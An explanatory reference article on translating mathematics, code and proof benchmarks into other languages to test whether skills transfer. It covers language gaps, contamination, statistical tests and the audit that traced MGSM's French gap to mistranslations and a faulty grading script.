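# Translating reasoning benchmarks into other human, programming and proof languages to test whether skills transfer

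## What it means to translate a benchmark, and why it is done

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, each with a rule for marking the answer, that researchers use to compare AI models. Many of the best-known benchmarks in mathematics and programming were first written only in English, and questions that called for a program required it to be in Python. Translating a benchmark means rewriting its questions in another language and giving the new version to the same models. The new language can be a human language such as German or Swahili, a programming language such as Rust, or a proof language such as Lean, in which people write mathematics so exactly that a computer can check every step.

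Researchers translate benchmarks because a high score on one version doesn't show whether a model has learned the underlying skill. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns from an enormous amount of text, and the mathematics in that text is overwhelmingly in English. A model that solves an algebra problem in English may have learned algebra, or only what English algebra problems look like and how their solutions usually run. If it has learned algebra, it should have little trouble with the same problem in Swahili. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025), a Google paper, describes the ideal as mathematical reasoning that is learned in English and applies equally in Swahili, with only the wording changed. Using a skill learned in one language to succeed in another is called transfer.

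The source language is the language an item was originally written in, and the target language is the one it is translated into. Parallel items are versions of the same item in two or more languages. The language gap is a model's score in the source language minus its score in the target language on parallel items, so a model that scores 90% on English originals and 70% on their Swahili translations has a gap of 20 points.

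### Items and the rules that grade them

An item is a benchmark question together with the rule for grading its answer. Translation can damage either the question or the rule.

The simplest way to grade a model is by its final answer. A short script finds the number or formula that the model gives as its result and compares it with the stored answer, ignoring the working. GSM8K, released in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), is graded this way. It contains about 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic. In one of them, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, so each person gets 6. MATH, released in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021), contains 12,500 harder problems from high-school competitions.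 Its grader needs conventions for deciding when two answers are the same. For instance, 0.5 counts as 1/2, and units may be present or absent. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) avoids most of these conventions because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Each exam, set by the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), has 15 questions to be answered in three hours, and researchers treat each year's paper as a small benchmark.

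The method can credit a right answer reached by wrong reasoning, as Cobbe and colleagues themselves noted. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) add in *MathArena* that a model may reach the right answer by recognizing a pattern or trying every possibility. They also describe GSM8K and MATH as largely saturated, meaning strong models now answer almost every question correctly, so the scores no longer separate them.

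Code needs a different rule because any number of programs can do the same job, so comparing a model's program word by word with a stored one would fail many correct solutions. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, therefore ran the programs against unit tests, which call a function with a given input and compare the output with the right one. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 short Python functions with an average of 7.7 tests each. MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) has 974 short, beginner-level Python tasks with three tests each, which Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, gathered from paid contributors. LiveCodeBench, by Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), takes problems from programming contests, 511 of them in its first version, with about 17 tests each. It also includes the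 date of each contest, so an evaluator can count only problems newer than a model's training data. Passing the tests is good evidence that a function is correct but not proof, because the function may still fail on an untested input.

A proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, is a program that checks every step of a proof written in its own language and rejects the proof if any step does not follow. The best-known set of competition problems written in such languages is miniF2F, by Zheng, Han and Polu (2021).

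### One problem in four forms

A very small problem is enough to see what translation does to an item. In English:

> Twice a number plus 3 is 11. Find the number.

In German:

> Das Doppelte einer Zahl plus 3 ist 11. Finde die Zahl.

The answer is 4 in both versions, and the same script can grade them. But the English sentence can also mean twice the sum of a number and 3, which gives 2.5. The German above keeps that ambiguity. A translator who wrote "add 3 to the double of a number and you get 11" would remove it and make the German item slightly easier than the English one.

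As a Python item, the problem becomes the opening of a function, a description and some tests:

```python
def find_number(total):
    """Twice a number plus 3 is total. Return the number."""

assert find_number(11) == 4
assert find_number(3) == 0
```

The model has to write the missing body, such as `return (total - 3) / 2`. (With only the first test, `return 4` would also pass.) This task differs slightly from the original, because the model needs a rule that works for any total and the computer does the arithmetic.

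In Lean the problem is a theorem:

```lean
theorem find_number (x : ℝ) (h : 2 * x + 3 = 11) : x = 4 := by
  sorry
```

The first bracket introduces a real number x. The second states the assumption, labelled `h`, and the claim follows the last colon. `sorry` is a placeholder that the model must replace with a proof. The Lean version removes the ambiguity of the English sentence and specifies what kind of number x is, which the English left open. Much more importantly, it already contains the answer. The model no longer has to find the 4, only prove that it is right, and it can do so with the single word `linarith`, which calls a ready-made procedure for linear equations and inequalities. Zheng and colleagues met the same difficulty with competition problems that ask the solver to "find all numbers such that". They put the answer into the formal statement and conceded that proving it is "at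 times, a much easier exercise".

The Lean version of an item can also be harder than the English one, since a model that writes "4" with no working gets full marks in English and nothing in Lean. Whether the Lean version is easier or harder, a difference between a model's English and Lean scores reflects a change of task as well as a change of language. A difference between its English and German scores reflects only the change of language.

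### Why researchers translate

The most theoretical reason to translate a benchmark is to learn whether a skill is general. *MultiPL-E* (Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues, 2022) translates HumanEval and MBPP into 18 more programming languages to test whether models can transfer knowledge from one language to another. Unit tests make this practical because the translator needs to convert only the function's opening line, the description and the tests, not the solution, which the model has to write.

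Mathematics suits the purpose for a similar reason. Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, point out that a mathematical problem has the same answer in every language, whereas the right answer to a medical question may change because recommended drugs differ by region. They also explain that the items have to be parallel because separately written English and Danish benchmarks would differ in difficulty, format and topics, any of which could cause a difference in scores.

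Other researchers translate for the sake of users. Cassano and colleagues had in mind the many software engineers who do not work in Python. For human languages the alternative is to write new questions with native speakers, which is expensive, and *PluraMath* (2026) gives that cost as the reason why translation has become the dominant method. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) traces the habit back to XNLI, an English set that its makers translated in 2018. (NLP is natural language processing, the study of human language by computer.)

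*ADAGE* (2026), a paper on reasoning with proverbs, raises a serious objection to this use of translation. It argues that machine-translated benchmarks create an "illusion of multilingual competence" because they test whether a model can apply English-centered analogies in another language, but not whether it can reason within another culture. The objection is strongest for proverbs, customs and law. It is weaker for school arithmetic, but still applies because word problems mention dollars and miles. Enevoldsen and colleagues had their translators replace currencies, units and cultural references with local ones, and they count two items as equivalent when the reasoning steps and operations match, even if the text differs.

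Another reason to translate a benchmark is to avoid contamination, the presence of benchmark items or their solutions in a model's training data, which lets the model answer from memory. Contamination is common. Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval by hand because solutions to existing contest problems were already widespread on GitHub. Jain and colleagues found that several models scored much lower on contest problems published after the models' training data ended, and Balunovic and colleagues found strong signs of contamination in AIME 2024. Translation seems to avoid this problem, since a model that has memorized the English wording of an item has probably never seen it in Swahili.

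Translating a benchmark may not stop models from benefiting from memorized answers. In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained models on translated test sets. Scores rose, and the usual detection methods missed the contamination. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) trained four small models on Arabic versions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and then tested them on the English original. All four improved with more Arabic exposure, one from 57.7% to 69.0% and another only from 55.3% to 58.1%. On a reading test, where the relevant passage comes with the question, there was no common pattern. These experiments used far more concentrated exposure than an accidental leak would, and they tested transfer from a translation to the original, whereas the concern with translated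 benchmarks is transfer from the original to the translation. Still, they show that a memorized answer can survive a change of language, so writing new problems is a safer remedy than translating old ones.

The last motive applies only to proof languages. Checking a final answer doesn't test the argument behind it, and an argument in ordinary words needs a competent reader. For the proofs in MathArena, Balunovic and colleagues had two expert judges grade each solution. Once the statement and the proof are in Lean, a computer can check the proof mechanically with almost no effort. The drawback, as the small example shows, is that the translated statement may no longer match the original problem.

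### Four causes of a lower score

Suppose that a model solves an item in the source language and fails the parallel item in the target language. There are four possible causes:

1. The skill is missing. The model can handle the problem only in the form in which it learned such problems.
2. The model did not understand the question, for example because it took the Swahili word for "twice" to mean something else.
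3. The model found the solution but could not express it. It may have the right method and write a Rust program that does not compile, or know a proof and be unable to put it into Lean.
4. The item or its grading changed. The translator made a mistake, or the script misreads a correct answer.

This reference sorts its findings by these four causes, which call for different conclusions. A missing skill is evidence against the claim that the model has a general ability. If the model fails to understand the problem or express its answer, it is weak in that language, but its reasoning may be sound. If translation changed the item, the result is not evidence about the model.

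Experiments can separate some of the causes of a score gap between languages. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (Kang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) studies models that write their reasoning trace, the intermediate text before the final answer, mostly in English whatever the language of the question. On easy mathematics problems, one small model, Qwen3-4B, scored 96.5% in English and 29.3% in Swahili. When the researchers placed the English text of the question at the start of the trace, the Swahili score rose to 88.0%. When they instead took the answer from the trace and ignored the final reply, it rose only to 31.7%. Most of this gap therefore came from understanding the question and very little from expressing the answer, and the model could largely do the mathematics. However, supplying the English text also corrects for a faulty Swahili translation,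 so the experiment by itself does not show whether the model misread the question or the translation was wrong.

Errors in a translated benchmark can produce a large gap between languages on their own. Peter and colleagues first measured GPT-5 on MGSM, a translation of GSM8K problems into ten languages, and found 97.6% accuracy in English against 80.0% in French. Part of the problem was that the script that extracted the answers assumed English number formats, so it read "2.000", which French writers may use for two thousand, as 2. With a better script and corrected questions, the gap shrank from 17.6 points to 1.2.

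Whether a failure to express a solution in the target language should count against a model depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends defining the "measurement construct", the specific capability under test, before running any tests. The paper comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union. A program that does not compile is a failure if the evaluator is testing whether a model can write Rust. But it doesn't show whether the model can find the right algorithm, so an evaluator testing that has to look for the algorithm elsewhere, perhaps in the reasoning trace or in the same model's Python.

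## How transfer is measured

Most studies of transfer start by measuring the language gap. If a model solves 240 of 250 English items (96%) and 232 of their Swahili translations (92.8%), the gap is 3.2 percentage points. Part of any gap is due to chance, because its size depends on which 250 items the benchmark contains.

### How much of a gap is noise

A benchmark is a sample of the problems that call for a skill, and another 250 problems of the same kind would give a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats the items as a random draw from an unlimited pool of possible questions. If a model solves a share p of n items, the standard error of its score, roughly the typical distance between that score and the one it would get on the whole pool, is

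> √( p × (1 − p) / n )

A score of 96% on 250 items has a standard error of 1.24 points, so its 95% confidence interval extends about 2.4 points (1.96 standard errors) to either side. After correcting the test, Peter and colleagues still found a gap of 1.2 points, or three questions, between GPT-5's English and French scores.

The difference between two scores has a wider margin still if we treat them as unrelated, because both are uncertain. For the English and Swahili scores above it is 4.0 points, more than the gap itself. But the scores are related. The items pose the same problems, and a problem that is hard in English is usually hard in Swahili too. A paired comparison makes use of this by looking at the two results for each problem:

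| | Solved in Swahili | Failed in Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| **Solved in English** | 228 | 12 |
| **Failed in English** | 4 | 6 |

The 234 problems with the same result in both languages carry no information about the difference. That leaves 16, of which the model solved b = 12 only in English and c = 4 only in Swahili. If the language made no difference, each of the 16 would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a tossed coin. McNemar's statistic measures how uneven the split is:

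> (b − c)² / (b + c) = (12 − 4)² / (12 + 4) = 64 / 16 = 4.0

Chance alone gives a value of 4.0 or more with a probability (p-value) of about 0.046, just below the conventional significance threshold of 0.05. However, that probability comes from a smooth curve that approximates coin tosses, and 16 tosses are too few for the approximation to be accurate. The exact binomial test, which counts the possible outcomes, gives 0.077. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, uses the exact test whenever fewer than 25 items differ. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) instead subtracts 1 from the difference between b and c before squaring it, which here gives a value of 3.06 and a p-value of 0.080. Both p-values are above 0.05, so the 3.2-point gap is not significant.

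The exact test also sets a minimum size for a significant gap. If a model solves five problems only in English and none only in Swahili, the p-value is 0.0625, and with six it is 0.031. So in a single run on 250 items, a gap must be at least six questions (2.4 points) to be significant at the 0.05 level. For a gap of three questions, the p-value is at least 0.25.

Testing many languages creates another difficulty, because some differences will look significant by chance. *Which Language Should a Skeleton Speak?* (2026), which compares English with other languages for the outline of a model's reasoning, ran McNemar's test on 95 pairs. Six had p-values below 0.05, but about five would do so even if no real difference existed. Holm's procedure corrects for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. Chandrahas applied it to the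 published scores of nine models on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. (Only total scores were public, so he could not use the more sensitive paired test.)

An average over many languages looks more precise than it is. MGSM's 2,500 items are only 250 problems, each in ten languages. When Miller treated each problem and its translations as one cluster, the standard error for Anthropic's models rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

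A model picks its words partly at random and may solve an item once and fail it the next time, so evaluators can ask each question several times and average the results. Miller calculates that when the difficulty of the items is spread evenly, asking twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third and asking four times halves it. No amount of repetition cuts it by more than two thirds, because the variance from the choice of items remains. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

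Changing the numbers in a word problem can change the measured gap between languages. In *MGSM-Pro*, Xu, Uemura and colleagues (2026) turned 248 MGSM problems into templates and generated five versions of each with new numbers, in nine languages. With the new numbers, GPT-4.1's gap between English and Igbo grew from 17.4 to 23.0 points, while the gap between English and Chinese shrank from 6.5 to 2.9. Its English score fell from 96.4% to 81.5%, so the original numbers were probably easier or already familiar to it. The researchers recommend using at least five versions of every problem.

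### Training in one language and testing in another

The gap between a model's scores in two languages cannot show where a skill came from. A model that scores 90% in both English and German may have learned algebra from English texts and carried it over, or learned it separately from German texts, since plenty of German mathematics is available for training. A large gap doesn't rule out transfer. If a model scores 90% in English and 50% in Swahili but saw almost no Swahili mathematics in training, all of its Swahili score may come from what it learned in English.

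The stronger test is to measure a model's performance in several languages before and after training it further on problems in just one of them. If it improves in Swahili after extra training in English alone, the English training caused the improvement. *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind, with training on 1,000 English problems from MATH and tests in eleven languages. The training used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes solutions and a program rewards the good ones.

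A gain in the second language may not mean that a skill transferred. Part of the gain may be better presentation, because Yang and colleagues rewarded proper formatting and replies in the requested language as well as correct answers. The model had also been trained on text in many languages before the experiment, so the English training may have brought out a skill it already had in Swahili.

*Isolating the Language Shell* (2026) tries to keep the training content fixed by using examples that contain the same reasoning steps in different languages. As a control, a model rewrites the English examples in English, keeping every step in order, which helps separate the effect of rewriting from the effect of language. Two training runs on the same data produce slightly different models, so for one of its comparisons the paper uses four random seeds (starting points for the random choices in training)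 and calculates confidence intervals that account for variation across both seeds and items.

To summarize how much of a gain carries over, Yang and colleagues use the Multilingual Transferability Index (MTI), which they take from earlier work. The calculation starts with the relative gain on a benchmark b in a language l:

> ΔR(b, l) = (accuracy after training − accuracy before training) / accuracy before training

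If the training used several languages, their relative gains are averaged to give ΔR(b, train). The index for a language u that was not part of the training is then

> MTI(u) = (1 / |B|) × Σ [ ΔR(b, u) / ΔR(b, train) ]

where the sum runs over all benchmarks b in the set B, and |B| is the number of benchmarks. An index of 1 means that the relative gain in the new language equals the gain in the training language. Lower values mean weaker relative transfer and higher values stronger.

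If English training raises a model's score on a single benchmark from 40% to 50% in English and from 10% to 15% in Swahili, the relative gains are 25% and 50%, so the index is 2. That suggests excellent transfer, even though the model still fails 85% of the Swahili items, gained only half as many points in Swahili as in English, and now has a language gap of 35 points instead of 30.

The index measures relative gain, not ability, so a model can have a high index and low accuracy. Yang and colleagues gave the same English training to three versions of one model, and the ranking by index was the reverse of the ranking by final accuracy. The version specialized in mathematics had the highest index, 2.12, and the lowest average accuracy, 19.4%.

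The index is also unstable when scores are low. If the model in the example had solved 2 of 250 Swahili items before training and 4 afterwards, the two extra correct answers would give it a relative gain of 100% and an index of 4. A tiny gain in the training language also makes the index unstable, because that gain is the divisor. Yang and colleagues use the index only to supplement accuracy. They also repeated their main analyses with other measures, such as the ratio of the gains in points, and reached the same broad conclusions.

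### Comparisons that separate the causes

A model can score lower on a translated benchmark for four reasons: it lacks the skill, it misreads the question, it cannot express its solution in the new language, or the translation changed the item. To tell these causes apart, researchers change one part of the task and keep the rest the same.

| Change to the task | Result to look for | Likely explanation |
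|---|---|---|
| Translate only the question; the model still reasons and answers in the source language | A lower score than with the original question | The model misread the question, or the translation is faulty |
| Keep the translated question, but have the model write its reasoning trace in the source language | A higher score than with a trace in the target language | The model reasons less well in the target language |
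| Let the model run an interpreter, compiler or proof checker and correct its errors | A higher score than without the tool | The model had a solution but could not write it in a valid form |
| Ask for a solution in a familiar language first, then for a translation of it | A higher score than when the model works directly in the target language | The model has the method but cannot easily reach or express it in the target language |

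*Understand, Solve and Translate* (2025) makes the first two comparisons with Korean mathematics problems. It tests Korean questions with Korean reasoning, Korean questions with English reasoning, and English questions with English reasoning. Switching both the question and the reasoning from Korean to English raised performance by 11%, and the results for Korean questions with English reasoning help to show which change matters more. The paper leaves out English questions with Korean reasoning because models typically fail to keep reasoning in Korean when the question is in English.

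Requiring a model to reason in a particular language can lower its score. When Yang and colleagues gave their English-trained model no instruction about language, it replied in the wrong language 76% of the time and scored 57.8% on a translated version of MATH. When they told it to use the language of the question, wrong-language replies fell to 0.5% and the score fell to 54.2%. An evaluator who omits the instruction may believe that a model is reasoning in Swahili when it is reasoning in English.

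In comparisons for code, the model should see compiler errors but not unit test results, because failed tests show that its method is wrong, and a higher score could then come from a better algorithm. Asking for Python first and Rust second gives the model two attempts, so a fair control would give it two attempts in Rust.

*ITPEVAL* (Wu, George and Anandkumar, 2026) separates the difficulty of a proof language from the difficulty of its library, the large collection of theorems its users have already proved. Some of the paper's files define everything they need, while others come from real projects and depend on a library. A model that does much worse on the library files may know the language but not the library's names and conventions. The two sets contain different theorems, though, so some of the difference may come from the mathematics.

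### Translated tests in education

None of these comparisons shows directly whether a translation changed an item. Educational testers have long faced this problem, since pupils in different countries sit the same test in different languages. The International Test Commission, an association of testing specialists, publishes guidelines for translating and adapting tests. It recommends qualified translators, trials with the people who will take the test, and statistical evidence that the items work the same way in each version.

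Few makers of AI benchmarks translate their tests as carefully as the organizers of PISA, the OECD's international survey of 15-year-olds' skills. For the 2022 survey, they prepared source versions in English and French. In each country, two translators were to work independently, and a third person reconciled their versions. A separate team of trained verifiers then checked the result against the sources. Even so, 35 of the 87 reading items in Viet Nam did not fit the international pattern and needed their own statistical settings, and the OECD published the country's reading results with a warning note.

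Testers find such items by looking for differential item functioning: people of equal ability in two language groups succeed on an item at different rates. A difference in the overall success rate is not enough, since one group may simply be better at the subject. The Mantel-Haenszel check handles this by comparing like with like:

1. Give each person an ability score, usually the total score on the test.
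2. Sort everyone into bands of similar ability.
3. Within each band, count how many people in each group passed and failed the item.
4. Combine the bands into one odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of passing (passes divided by failures).

Suppose that 60 pupils take a test in English and 60 take it in Swahili, with these results on one item:

| Ability band | English: pass | English: fail | Swahili: pass | Swahili: fail |
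|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Higher | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Let A and B be the passes and failures in the English group, C and D those in the Swahili group, and N the number of pupils in the band. The combined odds ratio is

> Σ (A × D / N) / Σ (B × C / N) = (300/60 + 300/60) / (100/60 + 100/60) = 3

A ratio of 1 would mean that pupils of equal ability have equal odds in both languages. Here the odds are three times as high in English, so the item is worth checking. If we ignored ability, the ratio would be 4, because more of the English group is in the higher band. A significance test then shows whether chance could explain the ratio of 3.

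Researchers have begun to apply these checks to models. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) ran the Mantel-Haenszel check on 81 models, grouped by developer rather than by language, using a benchmark of harmful requests that a model should refuse. When they matched 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on overall refusal, 13 of the 398 items showed a difference between the two groups. When they matched the models separately within three types of request, only one item did. The result of the check therefore depends heavily on how researchers measure ability. The check also suits models less well than pupils, because there are few models, and those from one developer are not independent, since they share much of their training.

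Comparing language versions is harder because the same models take both. A model that scores 60% in Swahili and another that scores 60% in English are not equally able, since the first would probably do much better in English. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, addressed this problem without the Mantel-Haenszel method. They estimated the difficulty of each MGSM item in each of 11 languages from the answers of 102 models. They used the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking changed least between languages as anchors to align each language's difficulty scale with the English one. They then tested whether each remaining item had become harder or easier than the anchors implied.

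On average, 48.3% of the tested items shifted significantly in difficulty relative to English, with the highest rate, 63%, in Swahili and Telugu. The average shift was large enough to lower a model's chance of solving an item from 50% to about 24%, or to raise it to 76%. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger ones may be less sensitive to wording. Some of the shifts may come from the faulty MGSM translations that Peter and colleagues found.

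If translation made every item harder by the same amount, the anchors would shift too, and the method would wrongly attribute the whole change to the model's weakness in the language. The method also doesn't show why an item shifts. A mistranslated sentence and a correct sentence with a rare Swahili word can produce the same shift, but only the mistranslation is a fault in the test. Dhar and colleagues suggest retranslating or removing the items that shift. Removing them all would also hide real weaknesses in the models, so someone who reads the language has to check each one first.

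## Translating mathematics problems between human languages without changing them

A translator can change the answer to a mathematics problem by dropping a single "not". The stored answer stays the same, so the grading script marks correct answers to the translated problem as wrong. Researchers try to prevent such errors in different ways, depending mostly on how many problems they have to translate.

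### Professionals, models and native speakers

To build MGSM, Shi, Suzgun and colleagues (2022, *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners*) hired professionals to translate the first 250 problems of the GSM8K test set into Bengali, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Russian, Spanish, Swahili, Telugu and Thai. Every translator was a native speaker with at least two years of professional experience and signed a declaration not to use machine translation. The translation agency had another translator check a random sample. It also compared the translations with the output of popular translation programs, looking for long runs of identical words that would show a translator had used one. But most of the languages had only one translator, so nobody could compare two independent versions the way the organizers of PISA do.

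In the first MGSM tests, in 2022, Google's PaLM, the stronger of the two models tested, solved 62.4% of the English problems and 35.2% of the Swahili ones when it reasoned in the language of the question. Many 2025 models average more than 90%.

Professionals are affordable for 250 problems but not for many thousands. At Apple, Dobler, Lehnerer and colleagues (2026), in *mAceReason-Math*, therefore had Claude Sonnet 4, a model made by Anthropic, do the translating. Their collection of difficult problems, meant for training models as well as testing them, holds more than 140,000 translations and covers 14 languages, counting English. They worked in five steps:

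1. They cleaned the English originals. About 4% had to go, for instance because the problem referred to a missing diagram or contained its own answer. Another 11% needed small repairs, mostly the removal of labels such as "Task 5.4".
2. They translated 100 problems as a trial. Native speakers of ten languages rated 97% of these translations acceptable or excellent, and many of the bad ones had altered a formula.
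3. They improved the instructions and translated everything.
4. The model graded each translation against written criteria and rewrote it if necessary, up to five times. Translations that still failed were dropped.
5. Native speakers reviewed a test set of 190 problems. Only two translations in the final set still carried the rating "problematic".

The trial shows why formulas need protection. They are in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics, and a model may alter them while translating the words around them. The improved instructions told Claude to copy all LaTeX exactly, including the spaces, and to translate only ordinary words inside it. Decimals are an exception because German and several other languages use a decimal comma, so (11.2)³ becomes (11,2)³ in German.

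This method's weakness is that the same model translated the problems, graded the translations and corrected them, so a misunderstanding that causes a wrong translation may also lead the model to approve it. Native speakers provide an independent check, but Apple had no native-speaker reviewers for Swahili, Telugu and Bengali. Several of the smaller models score lowest in these languages, and without reviewers it is impossible to tell how much translation errors contribute to the low scores. Reviewers make mistakes too, so Dobler and colleagues did not adopt every suggestion. One reviewer wanted to replace "Folge", the correct German term for a mathematical sequence, with "Sequenz".

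Enevoldsen and colleagues combined the two methods for *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*. Their 24 translators were native speakers with a technical education who were allowed to use a language model, and all of them did. The researchers excluded the models the translators had used from the evaluation, so that no model could benefit from its own phrasing.

A researcher who can't read the target language can use back-translation, in which a second translator or program translates the new version back into English for comparison with the original. This quickly catches a wrong number or a lost "not". It is less reliable for subtler faults, because a fluent back-translator may tidy up a clumsy or ambiguous sentence, and because a difference may come from the second translation rather than the first. Back-translation is also very useful for showing an error to readers who don't know the language.

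### Errors in the MGSM questions

Careful procedures did not keep errors out of MGSM. In November 2025 Peter and colleagues published their audit of it. One of them, Markus Freitag, had also worked on the original benchmark. What made them suspicious was French. Models have far more French than Swahili to learn from, yet GPT-5 scored 15.2 points lower in French than in Swahili, and other models showed the same pattern. They looked at questions that models solved in one language and failed in another, and found mistranslations such as these in the German set. (The numbers in the last column are examples, to show the size of the effect.)

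| English original | German version, in English | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A glass costs $5, but "every second glass" costs 60% of that | "each additional glass" costs 60% of that | Ten glasses cost $32 instead of $40 |
| An orange costs "5 less" than a watermelon | "5 times less" | If the watermelon costs $10, the orange costs $2 instead of $5 |
| How many girls are "not in" the girl scouts? | How many girls are in the girl scouts? | The question asks for the other group |
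| Round prices to the nearest dollar | Round prices up | $3.25 becomes $4 instead of $3 |

Some errors don't lower the score. Another German question had "Thursday" where the English had "Tuesday", which strictly speaking made it impossible to solve. Most models worked out which day was meant and answered correctly, so the team found this error only by reading the question.

Some of the English originals were also faulty. In one, Adrien earned $40,000, 30 percent more than Lylah, and four years later both salaries had grown by 40 percent. Lylah's old salary was 40,000 / 1.3, or about $30,769, so their new total, which the question asks for, is about $99,077. The stored answer is 95,200, which is right only if Lylah earned 30 percent less than Adrien, or $28,000. Another question asks how long it takes to peel and cut 60 potatoes at 95 seconds each but doesn't say whether to answer in seconds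 (5,700) or minutes (95). In all, the team reworded 22 of the 250 English questions.

Translation copies a fault like this into every language, as happened in PolyMath, another translated mathematics benchmark. In *Discovered Problems in PolyMath Dataset*, a post on the benchmark's discussion page, dardem reported for the team behind *PluraMath* that three English items had wrong stored answers and that the errors had spread to the other languages. Wrong stored answers lower scores in every language, which hides how good the models are but need not create a gap between languages.

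### Errors in reading the answers

The other half of the French problem was the grading script, which came from the data-science website Kaggle. It looks for a keyword such as "Réponse" (answer), throws away everything before it, deletes all commas and takes the last number it finds, treating a dot as a decimal point. That works for English. In French and German a comma marks the decimals, and a dot or a space may separate the thousands. Running some replies through the published code by hand gives:

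| Reply | Intended number | Number the script extracts |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (English) | 2000 | 2000 |
| 2.000 (French) | 2000 | 2 |
| 2 000 (French) | 2000 | 000 |
| 18.00 (English) | 18 | 18 |
| 18,00 (French) | 18 | 1800 |

Bengali has its own digits, and ১৮ means 18. Shi and colleagues kept Arabic numerals in all the questions and answers so that one script could grade every language. But some models replied in Bengali digits, which the script did not match with the stored answers. Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 45.2% in Bengali under the old script and 86.4% on the same questions under a new one that converts the digits, so most of its apparent weakness in Bengali mathematics came from the grading.

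The new script takes the last number in the whole reply, drops a final ",00" or ".00", and deletes all remaining dots, commas and spaces. It can do this only because every MGSM answer is a whole number. It still turns a reply of "18.0" into 180. Peter and colleagues warn others to revise the script before using it for another benchmark.

### The French gap, step by step

With both repairs in hand, the team could measure what each contributed. These are GPT-5's scores:

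| Questions | Script | English | French | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 97.6% | 80.0% | 17.6 points |
| Original | New | 97.6% | 90.0% | 7.6 points |
| Corrected | New | 99.6% | 98.4% | 1.2 points |

The new script raised the French score by 10.0 points and left the English one alone. The corrected questions added another 8.4 points in French, but also 2.0 in English, because some of the English questions had been faulty too. So the gap is

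> 17.6 − 10.0 − 8.4 + 2.0 = 1.2 points

The split depends slightly on the order. Correcting the questions first raises the French score by 8.0 points, and the script then adds 10.4. In either order, grading accounts for more of the French gap than translation does.

After both repairs, the best and worst languages differ by 1.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.6 for GPT-5 and 2.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. English isn't the best language for any of the three. Smaller models are another matter. The next table gives each model's gap to English, in points, before and after the repairs:

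| Model | French before | French after | Swahili before | Swahili after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.2 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 17.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.4 | −0.4 | 5.6 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.6 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.2 | 4.0 | 13.2 | 12.0 |
| GPT OSS 20B | 13.2 | 2.0 | 22.0 | 18.4 |

After the corrections, the gap between English and French nearly disappears for every model, but the gap between English and Swahili barely changes for the three smaller models. GPT OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, scores 99.6% in English and 81.2% in Swahili on the corrected set. The difference is 46 of 250 questions, far too many to be due to chance.

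### Does the repair favor small gaps?

The team's method of repairing questions deserves some suspicion. Whenever a majority of strong models failed a translated question, Gemini 2.5 Pro translated it again and also checked that the new version kept all the relevant facts. If the models still failed the new version, the team repeated the process, or reworded the English original if it seemed ambiguous.

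Like removing every item that becomes harder in translation, this repair can hide real weaknesses. If strong models fail a correct Swahili question because of a rare word, Gemini writes a new version, perhaps with a more common word. If the models then solve it, the benchmark no longer shows the weakness. Nobody rechecks questions the models solved, so translations that happen to be easier than the originals stay in. Both effects raise scores in the target languages. The correction process therefore partly produces any near-zero gap for the strongest models.

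It is hard to say how much this matters. It can't explain the improvement from the new script, which involved no retranslation, and the German examples above are plainly errors. But when the team had Gemini 2.5 Flash sort the changes by type, the largest group was improvements in clarity and precision, ahead of corrected numbers and facts, and clearer questions may well be easier.

Peter and colleagues do not list this bias as a limitation, though they discuss related issues. They say that rewording the English questions may have changed their difficulty, which should be kept in mind when comparing scores on the corrected set with older ones. They concede that using Gemini to translate and check might favor Gemini, but consider the effect negligible because all strong models solve nearly all the problems. They also say that MGSM is now too easy to show whether strong models have gaps on harder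 problems.

The audit therefore gives convincing evidence that the old French gap was an artifact, but much weaker evidence that the strongest models have no gap. The smaller models' Swahili gaps look real, since the repair would tend to shrink them, but translation faults may still account for part of them. If a strong model guesses "Tuesday" from the context, the faulty question is not selected for repair, and a weaker model may then fail it.

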